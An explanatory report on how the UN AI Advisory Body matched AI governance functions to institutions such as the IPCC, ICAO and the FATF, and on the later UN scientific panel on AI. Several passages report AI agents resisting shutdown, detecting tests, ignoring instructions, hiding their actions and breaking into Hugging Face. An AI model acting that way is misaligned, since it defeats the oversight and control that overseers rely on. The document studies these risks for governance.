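# How the UN advisory body's 2023 interim report matched AI governance functions to the IPCC, ICAO, FATF, IAEA and CERN

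## What the interim report proposed and which institutions it matched to which functions

In December 2023 the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report lists seven functions that one or more international institutions should perform for AI. For most of these, it also names existing organisations, in fields ranging from climate science to bank messaging, whose experience might show how to perform them.

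Five organisations come up repeatedly in the debate that followed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets aviation standards and audits states against them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which is not based on a treaty, sets standards against money laundering and reviews whether countries follow them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and runs safeguards, a system of accounting, monitoring and inspections meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory that its member states fund and run jointly.

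### The Advisory Body

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. He chose them from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas and James Manyika co-chaired the body.

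The terms of reference asked for two reports. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to give a high-level analysis of options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". The mandate therefore allowed for an agency but did not require one. The 39 members delivered the interim report on 21 December, about eight weeks after they started, and the final report came out under the same title in September 2024. The interim report says that it represents a majority consensus and that no member need endorse every point. Some of the loose ends described below are probably just the result of so many people writing it so quickly.

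### Form follows function

The Advisory Body started from the tasks of AI governance and left the choice of institutions to the next phase of its work, an approach it called "form follows function". Calls for "an IAEA for AI", by contrast, start from an institution. Almost all of what the body disclosed about its method is in three paragraphs.

In paragraph 43 the members listed eleven institutions whose functions they had reviewed, including the IPCC, ICAO, the FATF and the IAEA. The other seven are the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which watches for threats to the world financial system; ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names; the International Labour Organization (ILO); the International Maritime Organization (IMO); the International Telecommunication Union (ITU); SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments; and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. CERN is not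 named, but the list includes the words "among others", so the members may have reviewed it too.

In paragraph 44 they ruled out an exact copy of any existing model, because AI has too many kinds of stakeholders and uses. They then drew six lessons, each with names attached:

- building scientific consensus (IPCC);
- setting global standards and revising them (ICAO, ITU, IMO);
- capacity building, mutual assurance and monitoring (IAEA, ICAO);
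- networking and pooling research resources (CERN);
- engaging diverse stakeholders (ILO, ICANN);
- easing commercial flows and addressing systemic risks (SWIFT, FATF, FSB).

The outer space office drops out at this point and never returns.

The members divided the work into 15 narrower tasks, or subfunctions, based on a survey of existing research and a gap analysis of nine AI initiatives (paragraph 45). Three of the initiatives were the rules of a single jurisdiction: the EU AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 and China's interim measures on AI services. The others were the Council of Europe's draft convention, the OECD's AI Principles, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the UK AI Safety Summit, the Global Partnership on AI and, counted as one, the Partnership on AI and the "Foundation Model Forum". The report includes neither the survey's reading list nor the results of the gap analysis, so readers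 cannot trace why the members chose a given subfunction or thought a given institution offered useful lessons for it.

### The seven functions and their models

In its press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) called the proposal to carry out seven functions the "central piece" of the interim report. The table lists each function, the models the members named in the text on that function, and the subfunctions they assigned to it.

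| Function | Models named in its text | Subfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the future directions and implications of AI | IPCC | 1–3 |
| 2. Make governance efforts interoperable and ground them in international norms | None; UNESCO and the ITU are forums to use | 7–10 |
| 3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk management frameworks | None; paragraph 44 credits ICAO, the ITU and the IMO with standards | 11 |
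| 4. Facilitate the development and use of AI for economic and social benefit | FATF, SWIFT | 4, 5, 11 |
| 5. Collaborate on talent, computing power, data and AI-enabled public goods | CERN, EMBL, ITER; the IAEA's diffusion of technology | 6 |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | IAEA reporting on nuclear safety and security; World Health Organization (WHO) disease surveillance; central banks' oversight of systemic risk | 13, 14 |
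| 7. Compliance and accountability based on norms | Reporting on the Sustainable Development Goals; Universal Periodic Review; World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute settlement | 12, 15 |

EMBL is the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, and ITER is an international fusion reactor project. In the Universal Periodic Review, UN member states examine one another's human rights records.

The Advisory Body listed six lessons and seven functions but never matched the two lists to each other. Two functions have no institutional model, and others have three or four. The members credited ICAO with two separate lessons in paragraph 44 but did not mention it in the text of any function.

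The members put the FATF under function 4, in a passage about what developers and users need, especially in the Global South: standards for labelling data, protocols for testing across borders, legal liability, and help with business development. They wrote that existing legal, financial and technical arrangements would have to evolve, and that the FATF and SWIFT offered lessons for that. Summaries get this match wrong more easily than the others, because the FATF reviews countries and puts pressure on those that fall short, which makes it look like a model for compliance. For compliance, the members looked to gentler UN practice, in which states report on themselves and on each other, and to the WTO for settling disputes.

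The interim report cites the IAEA twice, once for spreading technology and once for "mutual reassurance on nuclear safety and nuclear security". Neither reference is to safeguards, the inspections that most people have in mind when they propose an IAEA for AI. The closest is the single word "monitoring" in paragraph 44. Even under subfunction 15, monitoring and verification, the members cited states' reports on the Sustainable Development Goals and the Universal Periodic Review rather than inspections.

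The wording of the matches is also tentative. The members wrote that a body might work "in a manner similar to" the IPCC, that pooled resources would be "analogous to" CERN, and that reporting "can be inspired by" the IAEA. These are suggestions for further study, and eight weeks of work is too little to justify treating them as designs.

### Hardness and timeframes

The Advisory Body also drew the seven functions as a pyramid, with horizon scanning and scientific consensus at the bottom and compliance at the top, along an axis labelled institutional "hardness". It never defined the word, as the law professor David Kaye pointed out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). He guessed that the scale runs from soft law to hard law. That reading fits the top and bottom of the pyramid better than the middle, where sharing data, computing power and talent ranks as harder than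 setting standards, even though standards can impose obligations that a shared data centre does not. Perhaps the members meant how much money, staff and authority each function would need.

Timeframes are more concrete. For each subfunction the members gave a possible time needed to institutionalise it:

| Possible timeframe | Subfunctions |
|---|---|
| 6–12 months | 1 scientific assessment; 2 horizon scanning; 3 risk classification; 7 inclusive participation; 8 convening and international learning; 9 international coordination |
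| 12–24 months | 4 access to benefits; 5 capacity building; 6 joint research and development; 10 policy harmonisation and norm alignment; 11 standard setting |
| 24–36 months | 12 norm elaboration |
| More than 36 months | 13 enforcement; 14 stabilisation and response; 15 monitoring and verification |

Discussion and research generally come early, and enforcement comes late. The timeframes do not quite follow the order of the pyramid, since norm elaboration, part of function 7 at the top, has a shorter timeframe than either subfunction of function 6.

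The interim report's description of Function 6 opens with the dangers of AI. AI models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, AI-enabled cyber tools could threaten critical infrastructure, and bots could damage markets and public institutions. The advisory body's members also would not rule out a rogue AI escaping control. From these risks they concluded that the world needs a global capacity to monitor, report and respond rapidly to "systemic vulnerabilities and disruptions to international stability".

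A "techno-prudential" framework would borrow from macroprudential policy, the branch of financial oversight that tries to make the whole banking system resilient instead of checking banks one at a time. It would combine frameworks that countries had developed nationally, and it would have to rest on human rights principles. Reporting could follow the models of the IAEA for nuclear safety and security and the WHO for disease outbreaks.

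Subfunction 13 in the interim report, enforcement, covers mutual reassurance schemes, information sharing that respects commercial and national secrets, dispute resolution and liability. For subfunction 14, stabilisation and response, the report calls for a collectively maintained emergency capacity, including "off-switches". It gives both a timeframe of more than 36 months, which means after December 2026 when counted from the report's date.

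The parts of the scheme don't match very well. The institutions used as models deal with reporting and resilience, and none is a precedent for a jointly held off-switch, the scheme's most drastic item. The report lists enforcement under emergency response, though most readers would look for it under compliance. Dispute resolution appears in the texts of functions 4 and 7 and in subfunction 13. Function 6 is labelled "reporting and peer review" in the pyramid, but its text never mentions peer review.

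Subfunction 1 is called "scientific assessment", but it describes a public review of international, regional and national AI policies at least every six months. Subfunction 3 would rate existing and upcoming AI models on a scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. That is closer to the work of a product safety regulator than to anything the IPCC does, but the members placed it under the function for which the IPCC is the only institutional model.

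### Where the approach came from

Several groups were working along the same lines in 2023. In July, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had identified eight governance functions. Four concerned research and the spread of technology, and four concerned making rules and enforcing them. They grouped these into four idealised institutions, each with precedents:

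- a Commission on Frontier AI, to build expert consensus, after the IPCC and similar panels on biodiversity and ozone;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance, after ICAO, the IAEA and the FATF;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to widen access, after Gavi, the public-private alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank;
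- an AI Safety Project, to give safety researchers computing power and access to models, after CERN and ITER.

Ho and colleagues' proposals resemble the interim report's, but they did treat the FATF as a model for monitoring compliance, which may be the source of the common misreading of the interim report. They used CERN as a precedent for research on making AI safe, whereas the Advisory Body used it as a precedent for giving people access to data, computing power and talent to support development goals. None of the Advisory Body's seven functions is devoted to safety research or to controlling inputs such as chips and data, both of which Ho and colleagues included. They also described what could go wrong with each institution, from politicised science to states declining to join, which the interim report does not do.

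The word "techno-prudential" is easier to trace. In August 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the company Inflection AI, proposed "technoprudentialism" in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI power paradox*. They wanted institutions that would find and reduce AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation, as the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund try to do for finance. In a one-page definition, *Technoprudentialism* (2023), Bremmer's consultancy, Eurasia Group, also hoped that such governance would sit "above" geopolitics because everyone would recognise it as too important a public good to be subject to geopolitical competition.

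The essay called for at least three regimes. A companion sheet, Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), lists a precedent for each. A scientific panel would be modelled on the IPCC. A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the FSB, would respond to crises. An arms control regime between the United States, China and their largest technology companies would verify limits on inputs such as advanced chips and data centres.

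Bremmer joined the Advisory Body two months later, and the techno-prudential idea then appeared in function 6 with the same comparison to financial oversight. The two are probably connected, but this is an inference, because the interim report cites no source for the idea. It doesn't cite Ho and colleagues either. The interim report's version is also much weaker. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their board to have clear authority to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had uploaded, or to direct national authorities to do so. The interim report says only that a techno-prudential model "may help" to insulate the world against risks to stability, and it omits the arms control regime between the two powers.

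Microsoft arrived at a similar method. The company invited experts on the various institutions to a workshop in October 2023 and published their case studies the following year as Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). Brad Smith, the company's president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote in the foreword that the question should be "less about which institutional analogy is most apt" and more about which governance functions apply to AI. The study has four functions:

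- managing globally significant risks (IAEA, FSB);
- setting standards and getting states to apply them (ICAO, IAEA, FATF, FSB and the Basel Committee of banking supervisors);
- building scientific consensus (IPCC);
- widening access to resources (CERN, IAEA).

The study discloses that Crampton was a member of the Advisory Body in a personal capacity. The two efforts were therefore in contact, but this doesn't show who influenced whom, since the workshop took place in the same month that the Advisory Body began. Microsoft would also be subject to any regime that resulted. Still, groups with quite different interests converged on putting functions first, which suggests that the approach is sensible, though not whether any of the precedents is a good one.

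### Does the method hold up?

In the April 2024 draft study *AI Global Governance*, two civil society organisations, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law, objected that the Advisory Body had cited existing institutions as examples without analysing how effective they are or how they affect human rights (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024). The text of the interim report shows that they were correct. It gives no institution more than a sentence or two, and it contains no discussion of whether any of the models had worked in its own field.

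The study sorted 17 mechanisms from the interim report and the academic literature, one of which did not yet exist, by primary function. It then assessed which internationally recognised rights each mechanism helps or harms and examined its procedures: what it publishes, who funds it, whether outsiders can take part, and whether people it harms have any remedy. The study advised against using the FATF, SWIFT or the UN's High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development as models. The FATF and SWIFT were the only mechanisms the Advisory Body had named for function 4.

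Canales and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was thin. They relied mainly on public sources such as press reports, academic papers and the publications of advocacy groups, with a limited number of interviews, and they said that the result was not a full human rights impact assessment. A larger problem is that they applied a different test from the one they had found missing. They criticised the FATF for opaque procedures and for rules that cut vulnerable groups off from banking, but did not measure whether it gets countries to adopt its standards. On that point, Microsoft called the FATF's peer reviews "nimble and effective". Both judgements can be true, and someone choosing a model for AI would want to know both whether an institution secures compliance and how its rules affect people.

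Their regrouping of the functions is easier to accept. They merged the seven into four: scientific work with risk monitoring, coordination of norms and technical standards, access to knowledge and infrastructure, and accountability with rapid response. This removes most of the overlaps described above, including the one caused by function 6 having two different roles. They would also build the four in that order, because they think access and accountability need more agreement among states than yet exists.

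Kaye also complained that the Advisory Body had set out its functions without indicating which would be advisable now, so the list was only aspirational. The timeframes partly answer this, but they estimate how long a task would take, not how urgent it is. Kaye's deeper objection was that the members had diagnosed a concentration of power in a few companies and states, then prescribed interoperable rules, which suit multinational companies very well. Kaye asked why countries should not regulate differently and why there was no mention of competition law. Kaye also found it glaring that the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights did not appear once in a text that claimed to rest on human rights law.

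The Advisory Body made its choices nine months later in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). Its first four recommendations were a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards and a network for capacity development, with a small office in the UN Secretariat as the "glue". These correspond roughly to functions 1, 2, 3 and 5. Function 6 had included an emergency capacity and off-switches. All that remains of it in these four recommendations is one agenda item for the policy dialogue, under which states could voluntarily share AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

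## Scientific assessment and the IPCC model

Governments have gone furthest with the first of the Advisory Body's seven functions, assessing where AI is heading. The IPCC was the only institutional model for this function. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, which has produced a preliminary report and a shorter brief. People often call it an IPCC for AI, though its procedures have less in common with the IPCC's than the nickname suggests.

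### How the IPCC produces a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, and it does no climate research of its own. Scientists, mostly unpaid, assess what others have already published. A report goes through roughly these steps:

1. Governments settle the scope. Experts draft an outline, and the plenary, in which every member government has a seat, approves it.
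2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists whom the governments have elected picks the teams.
3. The authors assess the published research and write a first draft, which outside experts review.
4. The authors revise. Experts and governments both review the second draft, together with a first version of the short summary for policymakers.
5. Government delegates approve the summary line by line and by consensus, with authors in the room to check that each change still fits the underlying chapters. The delegates accept the long report as a whole, without editing it.

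Tony Oweke wrote in a June 2026 article, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, that a full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. Oweke is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

The last step accounts for much of the delay because it lets any government hold up a sentence, and Oweke noted that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But it also gives the IPCC its political weight, since a government that has agreed to every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it afterwards. Researchers at SWP, a German foreign policy institute, describe the result as a "scientifically authoritative but politically legitimized consensus".

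### What the Advisory Body kept and changed

In its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body adopted the general idea of the IPCC, proposing that independent experts review the evidence and tell policymakers what it shows. They would also produce shared risk assessments and set standards for measuring AI's environmental impact. An "observatory" would coordinate research on how AI affects work, education, public health, and peace and security.

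The experts would report more often than the IPCC, "say every six months", which means twelve to fourteen reports in the time the IPCC needs for one cycle. The members also wanted arrangements with companies on access to information. The IPCC can rely on published research, but much of what a panel would want to know about the most advanced AI models, such as how they were trained and how they behaved in internal tests, is held by the companies that build them.

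In the text on this function, the members described governments only as readers and gave them no part in choosing the questions or approving the answers. This was arguably a bigger departure from the IPCC than the six-month cycle, but the members did not discuss it.

### The American objection

In March 2024 the Advisory Body briefed UN member states on its emerging proposals, including a scientific panel that would report every six months and give early warning of risks. The United States responded in a confidential paper to other governments, which Lynch (2024) quoted at length in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. The Biden administration called all proposals for new UN panels, funds and mechanisms "premature". It wrote that the scientific panel's experts might find it hard to reach "consensus" on the technical aspects of AI, which could make the exercise counterproductive.

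This worry is reasonable. When governments created the IPCC, climate scientists already had long records of measurements and a large published literature. Research on advanced AI is much younger, its subject can change while a report is being drafted, and outsiders cannot check many of the most important results. A panel that had to agree anyway might say very little, or it might present its members' hunches as science.

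The American paper also denied that the UN should be at the centre of international work on AI, and favoured strengthening existing agencies. A government with that view would probably have opposed the panel even if AI researchers had agreed about everything.

The UN AI Advisory Body's final report of September 2024 addressed the scientific half of the objection, perhaps unintentionally. It proposed a panel that would survey AI capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties each year, identifying where scientists agree on technology trends and where more research is needed. Such a panel could legitimately report that researchers disagree and explain why, so a lack of consensus is no longer an argument against having one. The panel would still find it hard to judge which claims are settled, and companies hold much of the evidence it would need.

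The members also lengthened the interval between main reports from six months to a year. They added quarterly digests on uses of AI for development and ad hoc reports on emerging issues such as new risks.

The advisory body's members also named a second precedent, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, but did not explain the choice. The General Assembly created the committee, which reports to it, in 1955, when scientists were still arguing over how much harm fallout from nuclear tests did. Because of that dispute, the committee is perhaps a better comparison than the IPCC on the question of consensus. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) points out that governments have set up many other such bodies over the last few decades, with varying structures.

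The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed splitting the work. The UN would run a slow process modeled on the IPCC, with governments deeply involved and several years between reports, while a separate international body continued to assess the risks of advanced AI every year. Carnegie's researchers warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN could weaken the treatment of risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. Governments later created roughly this kind of scientist-led process at the UN.

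### From resolution 79/325 to a working panel

In the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024, world leaders agreed to set up a panel. Working out the details took most of another year. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations began in January 2025, and by 12 May diplomats were on the fifth reading of a draft.

The main dispute was over government influence on the panel. Oweke recalls that the developing countries' bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which states could give the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep the big technology companies at a distance.

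In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise. Experts without current ties to industry or government would write the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it. The council would aim for consensus but could approve the report by a two-thirds majority. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would also require a two-thirds majority. They argued that the IPCC's consensus rule was a poor fit for a body that had to publish every year.

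Instead of such a council, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel is a single body of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. It produces an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and can also issue thematic briefs. Its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript.

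The panel's mandate is narrower than the Advisory Body's idea in two ways. It covers only the non-military domain, although the interim report's observatory was to look at peace and security. And its task is to synthesise existing research, so the panel largely depends on what companies choose to publish.

According to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, the selection rules allow no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation and require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Newsday reported that Secretary-General Guterres picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

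The United States demanded a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine's delegate objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The American objection had changed since 2024. The Trump administration now called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". This objection concerns who should do the work and has little to do with whether scientists can agree.

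The Advisory Body had guessed that scientific assessment would take six to twelve months to institutionalise. The panel members' three-year term began on 12 February 2026, nearly 26 months after the interim report. The panel first met on 3 March, with Guterres attending in New York, and first met in person in Madrid in April.

### The preliminary report and the Geneva Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after that first meeting. The members cover seven domains, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety. Their central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities.

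According to the findings, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The panel reported harms that are already happening, such as the spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and severe mental health incidents after chatbots reinforced users' beliefs. It also discussed at length AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions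 and growing evidence of cases where they did not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable.

The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. This is also the best argument for a panel that reports every year, because an assessment of AI agents that took six years would be mostly out of date when it was published.

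The Advisory Body had intended the panel to report disagreement, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not done so. The panel describes documenting scientific disagreements as part of its mandate, but in their view its members smoothed these over into a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Tucker and colleagues wanted competing positions set side by side, with calibrated language to show how strong the evidence for each one is. They also noted that the panel warns about companies assessing their own models, yet relies on evidence from those companies and groups close to them for its claims about capabilities.

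Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body, so at least one of the people who recommended the panel was unhappy with its first report. Some of the problems probably arose because the panel had only four months to write it, and the panel called it preliminary. But the complaint is similar to what the Americans predicted in 2024. If readers cannot see where the 40 experts disagree, they cannot tell an established finding from a view that most of the group shares.

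The report had its first official use within a week, when the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments and other interested parties, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says that the UN convened all 193 member states for it. According to a United Nations transcript, organisers planned for panel members or other experts to open the discussions and for governments and others to respond. The co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, would then draw on these contributions to produce a summary.

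A co-chairs' summary is not binding. The Advisory Body had compared the link between its proposed panel and policy dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conferences, but at those conferences governments negotiate decisions under a treaty. AI has no equivalent treaty, so the Dialogue has no obvious way to turn even a very persuasive scientific report into negotiated decisions.

### The brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

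In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the break-in the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), sets out the main findings.

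Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident, which happened outside a laboratory. The panel first concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Stopping this incident therefore does not show that people can reliably control more capable agents. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to take comfort from the uncertainty.

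The panel's brief assessed an incident at a named American company about two months after it happened. The IPCC model would have ruled out such a brief. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, the United States could have blocked any sentence of the summary, and it would very likely have blocked at least one.

### What speed and independence cost

This table sets the two bodies side by side. Most of it follows Oweke's comparison.

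| | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Six to seven years | One year, with thematic briefs in between |
| Role of governments | Help define the questions, review drafts, approve the summary line by line | Appoint the members; do not approve findings |
| Rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states decides them | Two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs decide them |
| Choice of experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects | The Secretary-General proposes a list; the General Assembly appoints |
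| Industry ties | Experts disclose interests confidentially; a standing committee reviews them | Four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company |

The assessment cycles of the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity are "infamously long", Oweke wrote, but they leave time for extensive review of drafts. The UN AI panel has less time for review, and its thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports. The September brief came out as an "advance unedited version". The panel's members meet mostly online, and they have had to invent their procedures while writing, because governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution instead. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the British delegate urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. In July,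 Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a clear methodology.

The panel's findings may still be correct, but IPCC drafts go through several rounds of review, and some of the reviewers work for governments that are eager to find errors.

The panel is free of line-by-line editing, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, but it is less independent in its funding and staffing than its name implies. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and that it had published no declarations of members' interests. They said this was not evidence of capture. Oweke adds that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, yet that office now coordinates it, with staff from other UN agencies.

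The question of interests became more pressing in late September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, and the September brief was unflattering to OpenAI. But the panel asks to be trusted because it is independent, and it would be in a better position if it had published the declarations of interest first.

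Government commitment is probably the larger loss. The IPCC's procedure forces governments to read the science, argue about it and approve a text. For the UN AI panel, 117 governments voted for the list of members, but none has approved a finding. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against the list. The two-thirds rule that Morse and colleagues proposed would have involved governments without giving any one of them a veto. It would have done little to commit the United States, which could have lost the vote and ignored the result.

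The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Oweke expects that what the members decide about procedure before then will determine whether governments treat the panel as an authority.

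## Standards and compliance: the ICAO and FATF models

The UN AI panel can tell governments what the evidence shows, but it can't make them act on it. ICAO and the FATF can't directly force governments to act either, since neither can fine them or send police across a border. Yet both get governments to rewrite their laws, and in much the same way. They set a standard, check whether each country meets it and publish the result. Other parties, mainly governments in aviation and banks in finance, then penalize countries that fall short.

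### How ICAO gets states to comply

Delegates from 52 nations met in Chicago in 1944 and negotiated the Chicago Convention, the treaty that set up ICAO. It now has 193 member states. In Microsoft's volume of case studies, David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe how a safety standard comes about:

1. ICAO's Council, on which 36 member states sit, refers a safety problem to the Air Navigation Commission, which has 19 members and 17 technical panels.
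2. Experts on the relevant panel research the problem and draft a standard, and the commission finalises it.
3. The Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds majority.
4. Member states have three months to object. Unless a majority of them do, the standard takes effect four months after the Council adopted it.
5. Each state writes the standard into its own law. A state that will not do so must notify ICAO of a "difference" between its rules and the standard.

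A state that notifies ICAO of a difference admits where it falls short of the standard, and other states can use that as grounds to withhold approvals from its airlines.

ICAO also audits its member states by comparing their laws and regulations with its standards, and it publishes the audit reports online, including any significant safety concerns. The auditors examine governments, leaving airlines and airports to national regulators.

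The pressure to comply comes from countries with large markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and puts them in Category 1 if they do and Category 2 if they don't. In May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines kept their existing US routes but could not add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023, after some technical help from the FAA. The EU instead bans individual airlines that it considers unsafe.

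This works for safety because nearly every government wants to prevent plane crashes. ICAO has struggled more with carbon emissions, where governments' interests diverge. China and Russia refused to join the voluntary first phase of its offsetting scheme, which runs through 2026, arguing that the targets would penalise developing countries. The EU has threatened to resume applying its own emissions rules to foreign airlines. AI would raise both kinds of problem. Governments probably agree that no model should help someone make a biological weapon, but they disagree about what a chatbot may say and who should bear the cost of slower development.

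### How the FATF does it without a treaty

The G7 founded the FATF in 1989. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but according to the FATF (2026), its global network now includes more than 200 jurisdictions.

Officials from FATF member countries evaluate one another's countries, checking whether each has the right laws and whether its authorities apply them effectively. In October 2025 the FATF (2025) adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, from a new round of evaluations that has tighter deadlines and puts more weight on results.

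The FATF can place countries with serious gaps on one of two public lists, which it updates three times a year. A country on the "grey list" has committed to fix its deficiencies by agreed deadlines while the FATF (2026) monitors it more closely. The harsher "black list" consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures against the first two and to require extra checks on business with Myanmar.

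Most of the grey list's force comes from how governments and banks use it, as the list is not officially coercive. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit tells American banks to consider the FATF's position when they review their own policies. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes the EU's own process for identifying high-risk countries. Julia Morse, who has written a book about the lists, explains in Microsoft's volume that foreign banks typically charge clients from listed countries more and delay their transactions. This penalises the country's whole banking sector, which gives its government a strong reason to act.

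Monaco joined the FATF grey list in June 2024. NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 the FATF had found the country's action plan substantially complete. On 30 October the FATF removed Monaco from the list, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Monaco had been listed for 28 months, as long as Mexico spent in Category 2. Vietnam stayed on the list, and *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that the FATF had warned it about slow reforms.

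Morse calls this market pressure "extremely effective". The FATF took ten countries off the grey list at three meetings between October 2025 and October 2026, which fits that view. But a removal only shows that a country has done what the FATF asked, not that criminals there launder less money. This is presumably why the new evaluations put more weight on results.

### From passing mention to template

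In its 2023 interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body associated ICAO with standards, capacity building and monitoring, and the FATF with commercial flows and systemic risks, but did not discuss published audits, lists or the loss of market access.

Nine months later, in the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body presented ICAO and the FATF as models of compliance. The members called ICAO an "imperfect analogy" but noted that it does not handle compliance from the top down. They wrote that the FATF could inspire other approaches to compliance "without recourse to treaties". They went further in a box on the lessons of past institutions, calling both "useful templates for AI" because they show how governments and others can make non-compliance costly. The box is slightly wrong to say that ICAO enforces its standards through market access, since member states do that and ICAO has no authority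 to.

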